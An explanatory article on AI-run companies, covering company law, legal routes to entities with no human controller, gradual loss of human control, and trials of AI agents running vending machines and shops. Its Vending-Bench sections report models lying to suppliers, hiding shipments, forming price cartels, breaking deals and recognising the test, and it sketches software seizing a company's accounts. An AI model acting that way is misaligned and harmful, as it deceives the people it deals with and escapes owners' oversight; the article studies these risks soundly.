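# Companies run by artificial intelligence, and whether corporate control of AI speeds the loss of human control

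## What does it mean for an AI to run a company?

An AI-run company is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the business decisions, even if people keep a legal right to overrule them. Most companies are some way from this. In *The rise of AI board members*, a review for the International Bar Association, Bana and Julka (2026) judge that most organisations are not yet ready to give an AI system a formal seat on the board. A few have done so anyway. In 2025, for example, Kazakhstan gave an AI system a voting seat on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna.

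Corporations build and sell the most capable AI systems, and it is an open question whether leaving AI in their hands makes people lose control of it sooner than they otherwise would. This question is related to whether AI can run a company, because AI might come to run the companies that own it. Much of the vocabulary for discussing both questions comes from company law.

### The parts of a corporation

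Business corporations are similar in every market economy. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that almost all large firms share: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

Legal personality means that the law treats a corporation as a separate person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and its owners' personal creditors cannot seize its assets. The owners are the shareholders, who provide capital in return for a share of the profits and a vote in the election of directors and on major transactions. Limited liability caps their losses at what they invested, so an investor can hold small pieces of many businesses without watching any of them closely. Armour and colleagues defend the rule as it applies to lenders and suppliers, who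 can adjust their terms to the risk. They are much less sure that it should apply to bystanders whom the company injures, who never had the chance to bargain.

Shareholders in a large company rarely manage it. They elect a board of directors, which hires officers, such as a chief executive. The officers propose and carry out decisions, and the board approves and monitors them. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a corporation's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and every director must be a human being. The section on officers has no such requirement. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause.

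Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. According to Delaware's guide to corporate law, care means making informed decisions, which includes critically reading what management supplies. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and it also forbids directors from having the company break the law for profit. Courts do not interfere with directors' decisions within those limits, even when a decision turns out to have been unwise.

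As a result, one group of people owns the business and another runs it, which is called the separation of ownership from control. *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (Watson, 2021) traces this separation to the English East India Company. The company's earlier funds had closed after a voyage or a series of voyages, but its 1657 charter set up a permanent fund of capital, and shareholders lost the power to overrule the directors who controlled the money. Such owners face the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests.

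Watson concludes that corporations are "already almost automated entities", so putting AI in the boardroom may be only a small last step. She argues that human directors' role already constrains them to build up the company's capital, and that they set aside much of their private conscience when acting in it. That seems right but incomplete. A human director can also refuse, resign, call a regulator or go to prison, and replacing directors with AI would remove all of these possibilities at once, which is not obviously a small change.

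### Five steps for a chain of vending machines

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

That framework (2026) also cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps to reach a goal. Each level is named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company needs a slightly different scale because it has a board and owners as well as a user.

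If a company has 300 vending machines in hospitals and railway stations, someone has to decide what to stock, what to charge, which sites to rent and whom to hire.

1. AI advises a manager. The software forecasts that the machine outside the maternity ward will run out of water by Thursday and suggests an order. The manager places that order, or a different one, or none.
2. AI decides and a manager approves. The software draws up every order, price change and delivery round for the week, and nothing happens until the manager clicks a button.
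3. AI manages under a human board. The manager has gone. The software buys stock, sets prices, bargains with hospitals over rent and engages the drivers. Three human directors meet every quarter, read its figures, and can replace it.
4. Software runs a subsidiary. A food distributor buys the chain and puts it into a separate company with no human director, in a country whose law permits that. Armour and Eidenmueller, in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, call this a self-driving subsidiary. The distributor's own directors can still sell it or close it.
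5. No human can intervene. The machines, the bank account and the site contracts belong to a legal entity whose governing documents hand every decision to software and give nobody the power to change it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's term for this is an algorithmic entity.

The fifth step goes beyond the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the observer can only watch or use an emergency off-switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is only limited reassurance, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a mediocre one work alone on a simple job. Restocking vending machines is fairly simple, so an owner could hand the chain to weak software and walk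 away. The chain might well go bankrupt, but until then people would have no more say over it than if the software were highly capable.

### When approval becomes a formality

The change comes partway through the second step, and probably nobody records the date. Suppose the software sends the manager 400 decisions a week. Spending 90 seconds on each takes ten hours, which is feasible. If the chain then grows tenfold, the same care would take 100 hours, so the manager starts approving decisions in batches, while the job title, contract and legal authority stay the same.

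Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping", and they conclude that an agent that can earn money once a user gives a simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They also ask whether an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gradually win consent to riskier actions.

There is some evidence on this from programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the AI developer Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic offered the figure as a reason for letting software do the reviewing, so it had an interest in making human review look weak. It also grants that most of the requests are probably safe and routine, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The share of bad requests that people catch would be a better measure of human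 review, but it can't be worked out from the approval rate.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users switch to automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. So people can still oversee an agent by watching for trouble instead of approving each action. This should work best where trouble shows quickly. A programmer may notice a broken program within minutes, but a ten-year lease on a bad site can look fine for a long time.

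The board has the same difficulty at the third step. Bana and Julka point out that directors depend on management for their information, and here the management is the software. *The Board Monitoring Function*, a paper on AI and large public companies, lists limits of time, information and composition that predate AI and that commentators have long blamed for weak boards. Bana and Julka hope directors will use their own AI tools to check what management tells them. That could help the vending company's directors, provided their tool draws on something other than the figures the managing software produced.

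In most countries, directors must be natural persons and cannot pass their fiduciary duties to a machine; British law requires at least one director who is an individual. A chain whose directors have not rejected a single proposal in five years is therefore still legally run by people. The AI system at Samruk-Kazyna has a title and a vote, but one vote on a board may have less influence on a company than pricing software that has neither. The term "AI-run company" describes a company where an AI's choices determine what happens, whoever holds legal authority.

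### AI in charge of companies, companies in charge of AI

The vending company probably rents the model underlying its software, rather than owning it outright, from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The developer decides how to train the model, when to update it and which instructions it will refuse. The vending company's directors have full legal authority over their company but almost no insight into the model that manages it.

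If several thousand retailers rent the same model, a single update from its developer could change prices and orders at all of them overnight. The developer's control over its AI then gives it some control over those companies, even if nobody at the developer wanted that.

Now suppose the developer goes through the same five steps. Its staff let the model write code, then let it propose how to train and test its successor, and approve the proposals in batches because there are too many to read. At that point the AI controls the company that used to control it, and that company supplies the managers of all the others. This can happen only if oversight inside the developer weakens as the work speeds up, and customers find it hard to switch to another supplier or go back to human managers. A retailer can do either much more easily if it keeps two suppliers and a manager who still knows how to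 order stock.

### Losing control, and whose control

Loss of human control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their lives. It could happen suddenly. For example, the vending software might copy itself to servers the company does not own, empty the bank account and lock out the staff, and the directors would know by evening that they had lost control.

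Humans could also lose control gradually, without anyone being locked out. The last employee who knew the suppliers retires. The wholesaler stops taking orders by telephone. After some years the directors still have the right to switch the software off, but doing so would leave 300 empty machines within a week and nobody able to fill them, so they leave it on. When the same thing happens across the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power, it is called gradual disempowerment. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish the immediate harms of autonomous AI, such as scams, from slower ones, such as the loss of human skills. An off-switch gives some protection against a sudden loss of control but little against a gradual one, because by the time people want to use it, they depend too heavily on the software to turn it off.

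Shareholders and the public control a company in different ways, and one group can lose control while the other keeps it. Shareholders vote, remove directors and sell their shares. The public relies on legislation, regulators and courts, and has informal influence because companies need workers and customers, who can leave. Suppose the vending company's owners ask for higher dividends, and the software delivers them by raising the price of water in hospitals at night, replacing the drivers with machines, and filing objections to the city's new sugar rules faster than the city's clerks can read them. The shareholders still have control because the company carried out their instruction, but patients, drivers and the city council have less influence than before. Conversely, scattered investors may have no idea what the software is doing while an inspector can still have the machines unplugged.

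Armour and Eidenmueller find this split in the self-driving subsidiary. Investors who dislike its decisions can still pursue the parent company's directors for setting it up that way. A stranger harmed by the subsidiary no longer has "a point of human contact", and the authors expect this to attract some firms as a way to avoid regulation and liability. Today company law exists mainly to help investors and managers do business cheaply. Once software can do the directors' work, the existing requirement that directors be human no longer serves that purpose. The reason to keep it would be to regulate the company by making sure that some person has the job of overseeing what it does.

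## Does company law already allow a company with no human in charge?

In the United States, it probably does. The rule that directors must be human applies only to companies that have directors, and a limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need any. An LLC's owners, called members, have limited liability like shareholders, but they decide how to run the business in a private contract called the operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that this freedom can be used to put software in charge. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) claims that an LLC gives software legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

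A lease can tie the rent to an inflation index, and a court will enforce whatever figure the index gives. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2015) extends this principle to software, arguing that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of a program. An operating agreement can therefore commit an LLC to act on a particular program's output. The program remains property with no rights of its own, but the LLC has legal rights and has agreed to follow the program.

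The program can be quite crude. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives the example of an online broker for computing capacity, which would need no new technology. The company would still need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer with authority only to respond to lawsuits.

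### Two companies that own each other

Suppose the founder of the vending machine chain wants it to outlive her without passing to anyone. Bayern's construction would take her four steps.

1. She forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. She gives each an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to the software, and transfers the machines, the site contracts and the software to them.
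3. She has A admit B as a member, and B admit A.
4. She withdraws from both.

A and B are now each other's only member, so no human owns either company. Their agreements leave every decision to the software, so the two companies never need to vote. The founder no longer has any right to change the price of water, and she cannot take the business back.

Bayern's original version used a single LLC whose only member withdrew, leaving it with no owner. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and the Revised Uniform LLC Act, a model for the statutes of Florida, Washington and Wyoming among others, describes LLCs as managed by members or managers. In earlier essays Scherer had argued that a memberless LLC could last only briefly under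 New York law or the uniform act. New York does dissolve an LLC that has no members, after a grace period. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, points out that this period is 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets.

Bayern replies that definitions cannot settle the matter. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute plainly provides for some LLCs to have no members for a while. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to start with no members, and sets no default deadline for replacing the last one to leave. On this reading, a founder in New York could write an agreement that allows a thousand years to replace the last member. The statute's wording may permit that, but a judge might not, because a grace period presumably exists so that somebody can take the last member's place, and the founder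 would be using it to make sure that nobody does.

The paired version avoids this difficulty. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the memberless LLC questionable but accepts that the pair works, since each company always has a member and American LLC statutes allow that member to be another company. Bayern reads Scherer as conceding the practical point too, because Scherer wrote that he saw no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

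To invalidate the pair, a judge would have to hold that ownership must eventually lead back to a human. Non-profit corporations make that harder to defend, because some have no shareholders or members, as LoPucki notes, and their boards choose their own successors. But those boards consist of people, so a court could treat them differently from the pair.

It would be enough for one state to allow a company with no human in charge, because American states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it. Denying legal personhood to AI, as a few states now do, would not obviously prevent such companies, because in Bayern's construction the legal person is the LLC.

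Bayern also describes a way to keep human members but leave them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or amendment. She then pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can now vote yes, so the members can never change the software's instructions. Four sympathisers could do much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. A law that only required companies to have human members would not prevent either arrangement.

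### Corporations and their directors

Bayern thought his technique could not work for a corporation, because a corporation must have a human board. LoPucki tested this in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the state's corporation statute requires directors to be human, but section 141(a) puts the board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's charter. So LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose charter abolishes the board and appoints BA 230 LLC as manager. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki concludes that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation, because software can control the LLC that manages it.

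The grant of a charter is weak evidence that a company can legally have no human in charge, because accepting a filing is not a court ruling. LoPucki offers stronger support by citing several corporate law scholars who treat the board as a default that founders can contract out of. He also describes two corporations that manage each other. Delaware bars a subsidiary from voting shares in its parent, because managers could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LoPucki's arrangement avoids this rule because each company's charter gives the other the power to manage it, so control doesn't depend on voting shares.

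Other countries are mostly stricter. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions and chose the legal form in each that would best suit an algorithmic entity. All eight require a company to have members or shareholders from the start, though these can be other companies. The other rules, as he found them in 2018, were as follows.

| Jurisdiction and form | Humans required | Two companies owning each other | Who receives the owners' names |
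|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Allowed | Nobody |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | Weakly restricted | The public |
| UK company | One director | Prohibited | The public |
| Chinese LLC | One director, one supervisor | Allowed | The government |
| German GmbH | One director | Allowed | The public |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | Allowed | The government |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Allowed | The government |
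| Swiss LLC | One managing director | Prohibited | The public |

Bayern and colleagues found that German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH, Germany's version of a limited liability company, can exist without members. A GmbH can lose its members by accident, for instance when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. The prevailing view is that such a company may survive only until somebody winds it up. One objection to letting it continue is that it has nobody to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues observe that software might now make them. They also say that a GmbH's sole member must be human. LoPucki disagrees, and he must be right, since German corporate groups contain many GmbHs owned by other companies. Either way, the director must be human.

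British law also has a looser form, the limited liability partnership, which needs two members, both of which can be companies, and no board. The members do not have to publish their agreement or even write it down. Bayern and colleagues see nothing in principle to stop two companies from forming such a partnership and treating a program's decisions as the partnership's own. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors of other companies, but the ban was not in force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017, and it would not apply to limited liability partnerships because they have no directors.

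LoPucki thinks a human director gives very little protection, because human directors are for hire. Nominee directors lend their names to companies that other people control. Their contracts typically require them to act only on written instructions and to resign on request. Leaked records from tax havens listed two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. Software that controlled a company's shares could hire such a director and dismiss anyone who hesitated.

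A director who simply obeys an AI breaches their fiduciary duty, so a British company with a puppet director could operate only as long as nobody enforced the rules. The paired LLCs, by contrast, may be entirely lawful.

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several American states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. Wyoming's 2021 law covers decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. It lets such an organisation register as an LLC only if the programs can be updated. An algorithmic entity whose software nobody can change would seem to fail that condition, so Wyoming's statute may be stricter on this point than the ordinary LLC statutes that Bayern relies on.

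### Stopping such companies

LoPucki believes that algorithmic entities would be a serious danger and that governments could do little to prevent them. Part of the reason is the variety of legal forms, which he calls the dispersion problem. If a state closed the LLC route, a founder could still use a limited partnership, which needs one general and one limited partner. Shell companies often fill these roles already. If every American state closed every route, a founder could still set up the entity in the Cayman Islands.

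A company can also move its legal home to another country without moving its offices or equipment. It can sell its assets to a new company abroad and then dissolve, merge into a foreign company, or in many places file papers to convert into one. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions offered some way in and out, while China and Japan offered none. Delaware and Nevada go further and let a company from outside the United States register with them while it keeps its existing registration, so it has a second legal home ready if the authorities in the first become hostile.

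Mobility of this kind would protect an online business better than a chain of vending machines. LoPucki grants that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions for doing business there, but he argues that governments seldom use these powers against foreign companies and usually defer to the law of the place that formed them. Governments do this by habit, not because the law requires it, at least outside the European Union, where treaty rights protect companies formed in other member states. A worried city government could unplug the vending machines in its hospitals wherever their owner was registered.

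Officials would first have to know that the company was run by software. LoPucki thinks the best way to find out is to make companies name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. An algorithmic entity would then have to admit that it had none or name a false one, and investigators of ordinary crime report that front men usually confess when confronted. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to require such disclosure had been before Congress for nine years, and he thought it unlikely to pass.

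LoPucki was wrong about Congress, which passed a disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. Companies began reporting in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted every company formed in the United States. The Act now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there. The gap LoPucki described has therefore reopened for American companies, and a pair of Delaware LLCs would have nothing to report.

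Large listed companies are better protected against hidden control by an algorithm. American securities law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of a public company's shares to disclose their identity and voting power. A filing that could not be traced to a human would attract investigators. LoPucki concludes that an algorithmic entity could hide its control of a public company only by committing securities fraud.

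### Whether the missing human matters

Bayern sees "few systematic downsides" in letting software run a company. He points out that a program with one "willing collaborator" who is a legal person can already do nearly everything such a company could do. Companies own most AI systems today, and the people in charge of those companies can defer to the software as much as they like. If they defer completely, the company looks the same from outside as one with no human in charge.

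LoPucki answers that removing the collaborator makes the company more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. Almost any human controller, however lax, would refuse to do some things, but software without sympathy might have no such limit. The point about ruthlessness is his weakest, because it depends on the software's design. Developers can program a system to refuse things that a greedy owner would do.

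LoPucki's argument about deterrence applies whatever the software is like. The threat of prison or of shame among friends and colleagues can deter a human controller, but a company without one has only its money to lose, and the software will protect that money only as far as its goal requires. Prosecutors may still be able to charge the founder, but LoPucki expects them to struggle to prove that someone who set a general goal, such as making a profit, intended a crime that the software committed years later.

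An algorithmic entity can copy itself cheaply by forming new companies. LoPucki says that forming one can take as little as an hour or cost as little as $70, though not both at once, since Delaware charged $1,000 for its one-hour service. He imagines an entity with a copy in each of ten jurisdictions, where each jurisdiction is 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. On average, one copy would survive. The chance that at least one survives is about 65% if the ten governments decide independently, and lower if they copy one another's laws, as governments often do. Even so, a company controlled by a human would find it harder to hedge this way, because it would have to recruit a trustworthy person for each copy, or put the same person in charge of all of them and give a court reason to treat them as one.

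So LoPucki seems right that the last human matters, even one who does almost nothing. It is less clear that many people would want to launch such a company. The founder gives up ownership permanently, and if the software starts buying stock that nobody wants, she cannot stop it.

LoPucki lists motives that might outweigh this, including terrorism, curiosity and escaping liability, and adds that a founder could program the entity to keep sending her money. Bayern and colleagues imagine a wealthy donor who wants to preserve an archive for ever and trusts software more than future trustees. These motives are real, but few ordinary business owners would share them, because someone who owns a profitable business, such as a vending chain, generally wants to keep it.

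### The self-driving subsidiary

A company can set up a self-driving subsidiary to get most of the benefit of an algorithmic entity without giving up ownership. Large companies already use subsidiaries for narrow purposes, and Armour and Eidenmueller thought in 2020 that automating the simplest ones might take little more than the technology of the time. They expected this to happen long before software could manage a whole company.

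In the United States, such a subsidiary would not need circular ownership or a founder who leaves. The food distributor that bought the vending chain could form an LLC, remain its only member, and adopt an operating agreement under which software buys the inventory and sets the prices. Bayern mentions this kind of arrangement but dismisses it as fragile, because a sole member can rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits. The distributor would want the arrangement mainly for that power, which is a defect if the aim is to free the software from its owner's control.

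The rest of the business case is about cost. Armour and Eidenmueller expect automation to reduce the number of people a company needs. They also expect it to ease the principal–agent problem, since automated decisions do not lack "fidelity" in the way a manager's might. A human manager of the vending chain might favour a supplier who takes him to football matches. Such gifts would not sway software, but an AI agent can still pursue its target in ways the owner never intended, so this saving is less certain than it sounds.

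Someone still has to choose the software's goals, select its data and test it, and Armour and Eidenmueller argue that these decisions matter more as fewer people are left to correct them. A badly chosen goal affects all 300 machines every day until someone at the parent notices, whereas one manager's mistaken purchase affects only one site.

In Britain or Germany the same subsidiary would need at least one human director. The distributor could appoint one of its own employees, who might hold the same post in twenty other subsidiaries. This would add very little to the cost, and an identifiable person would then owe duties to the company and could be asked what the software had been doing.

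### AI systems in the boardroom

The AI board appointments that make the news are quite different from these arrangements. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had put an algorithm called Vital on its board, and the press reported that Vital would vote on investments like any other member. Armour and Eidenmueller note that Vital was legally only an observer. The Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC) was more open about this in 2024, when it made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer.

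An observer can still have influence if the directors always follow its advice. British law calls a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow a "shadow director" and requires companies to disclose who that person is. The definition covers only persons, so it would not include a program that the directors always obeyed.

In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of one of its subsidiaries. It is easier to make a program chief executive than to give it a board seat, at least under a statute like Delaware's, which requires directors but not officers to be human. A chief executive has only the authority that the board delegates, and the board can take it back.

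Of the four, only the AI system at Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh fund, has a vote on a board. Its vote could break a tie among the human directors. Otherwise they can outvote it, and the state, which owns the fund, can change the board.

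## Can AI systems run a business today?

AI agents can already do most of the routine management of a very small business, but no public trial shows one keeping a business profitable for long without human help. The trials range from simulated vending machines to a real café and three small online firms. In most of them, the company that built the agent or the test also reported the results, and often nobody else has checked those results.

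### A simulated year with one vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a single vending machine. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The model must pay $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

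Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an offer. Honest suppliers also bargain hard, deliver late or go out of business. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. Andon added these problems after running real vending machines. The model has no human help and must stay organised through 3,000 to 6,000 messages using notes and reminders. It is told that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

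The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also describes how the models behaved. Each score is an average over several simulated years.

| Model and developer | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
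| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

The order below the top two is uncertain. Andon gives Opus 5's average a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is more than Opus 5's lead over Opus 5.5. The upward trend is much clearer. An earlier xAI model, Grok 4.3, finished with an average of $35, and the record across all developers has risen by roughly $800 a month.

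Andon has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulated year, so the best model earns about a quarter of that. But running GPT-6 Sol for the simulated year costs only $104 in OpenAI fees. A business with $14,000 a year to spend couldn't pay a human manager's salary, so its owner might reasonably accept software that misses most of the possible profit.

Andon measured these scores itself. The research institute Epoch AI also publishes them, but its *Vending-Bench 2* takes the results from Andon's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

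A model might also recognise the test. According to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon found that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench and remembered details of the benchmark's paper, including that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model thought the bankruptcy was a trap. It suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

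The model's suspicions were partly right, since the test does contain dishonest suppliers and planned bankruptcies. Recognising the test seems to have lowered the model's score in this case. A bolder model could use the same knowledge to set better prices, and its score would then overstate how well it could run a real machine.

### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda when it told another that it paid $1.00. It had requested the $1.00 price from the first supplier but had not received it. The second supplier matched the false price. In a different run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's price list.

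Other models cheated in ways that would be harder to excuse as bargaining. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw. An owner who checked only the bank balance would not notice any of this until somebody complained.

In a competitive version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon scores each one separately. Inc. Russia describes a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management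 accepted complaints throughout but never acted on them.

Over the whole series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechFeed adds that Opus abandoned a deal with Kimi and didn't tell Kimi for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices. Opus also started a wholesale business without being asked. It offered rivals bulk discounts on condition that they followed its retail pricing, and threatened a price war if they refused.

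It is unclear how much of this would happen in a real market. The models knew they were in a simulation, and Andon's researchers acknowledged they had too little data to confidently rank the models by reliability. Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. More worryingly, many real owners would give a similar instruction to make as much money as possible, and some would be too busy to read the complaints.

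TechFeed reports that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among Anthropic's recent models in the company's own audit. This result and the one from the year-long contest for money could both be correct, because the two tests put a model under different kinds of pressure.

Lying doesn't seem to be necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money without it. But improvements in conduct don't reliably carry over to the next release. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's new model had largely stopped using deception and made less money than its predecessors. The later Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and refused each time. An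 owner who accepts an update to a newer model may therefore get a manager that treats suppliers and competitors quite differently under the same instructions.

### When the market changes

Vending machine customers want much the same things from month to month. Skyfall AI, a start-up that sells software for running companies, has tested models in less stable conditions. Two of its founders built Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017.

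In late 2025 Skyfall published a simulator in which players run an amusement park. Human players did several times better than the leading AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Skyfall has since built a benchmark, Morpheus, to measure how models adapt when business conditions change. SoylentNews' *Startup Plans to Buy a Company and Run It With an AI* reports Skyfall's conclusion that existing models get worse rapidly when the market or customers' behaviour shifts. According to a Croatian report, Bug's *Startup traži uhodanu tvrtku. Žele ju prepustiti svom AI direktoru*, the models handled simple tasks well but struggled when their decisions had long-term consequences.

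This is plausible, and it matches the experience of people who have put agents in charge of real shops. But Skyfall sells an alternative to ordinary language models, so it benefits from results in which those models fail. The amusement park result is also nearly a year old. Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time, averaged just under $5,500 on Vending-Bench, and the best score has almost tripled since then.

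### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the shopkeeper Claudius and the experiment Project Vend. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the office's messaging system. Humans did the physical work.

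Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, including Dutch products that an employee wanted, but it was bad at making money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also describes an episode in which Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it sent several emails to the company's security team. It recovered after deciding that the episode had been an April Fools' joke, and Anthropic could not explain the episode or the recovery. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the vending business.

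Andon's other real vending machines did no better that summer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the company's agents as "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. The agents were competent at small tasks but poor at long-term planning, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers store credit at its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them at a very high interest rate.

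The second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. It gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers and put a second agent above it as chief executive. Anthropic found that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder describes the business as finally profitable but still prone to legal errors and open to manipulation.

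The sums were small. CalcSnippets' blog post *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI* cites Anthropic's figures of $408.75 in revenue on one good day and $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It also credits the new chief executive with cutting discounts by about 80%, which would be a large improvement because discounts had been one of Claudius's main weaknesses. But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management structure at overlapping times, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

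In a harsher test the same month, Anthropic's red team, which looks for weaknesses in its models, worked with *Wall Street Journal* journalists to set up a kiosk with one AI agent as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the shopkeeper had $1,000 to spend and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. The business was soon ruined, despite having an AI chief executive.

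Failures from 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the first phase of Project Vend, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, close to the limit its tests can measure. Those tasks are more clearly defined than running a shop, however.

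### A café in Stockholm

Andon later opened a store in San Francisco and then a café in Stockholm, both with AI managers. The café's manager, an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, started work on 18 April 2026. According to Business Today (2026), Mona chose the coffee beans, set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits. Human baristas make and serve the coffee.

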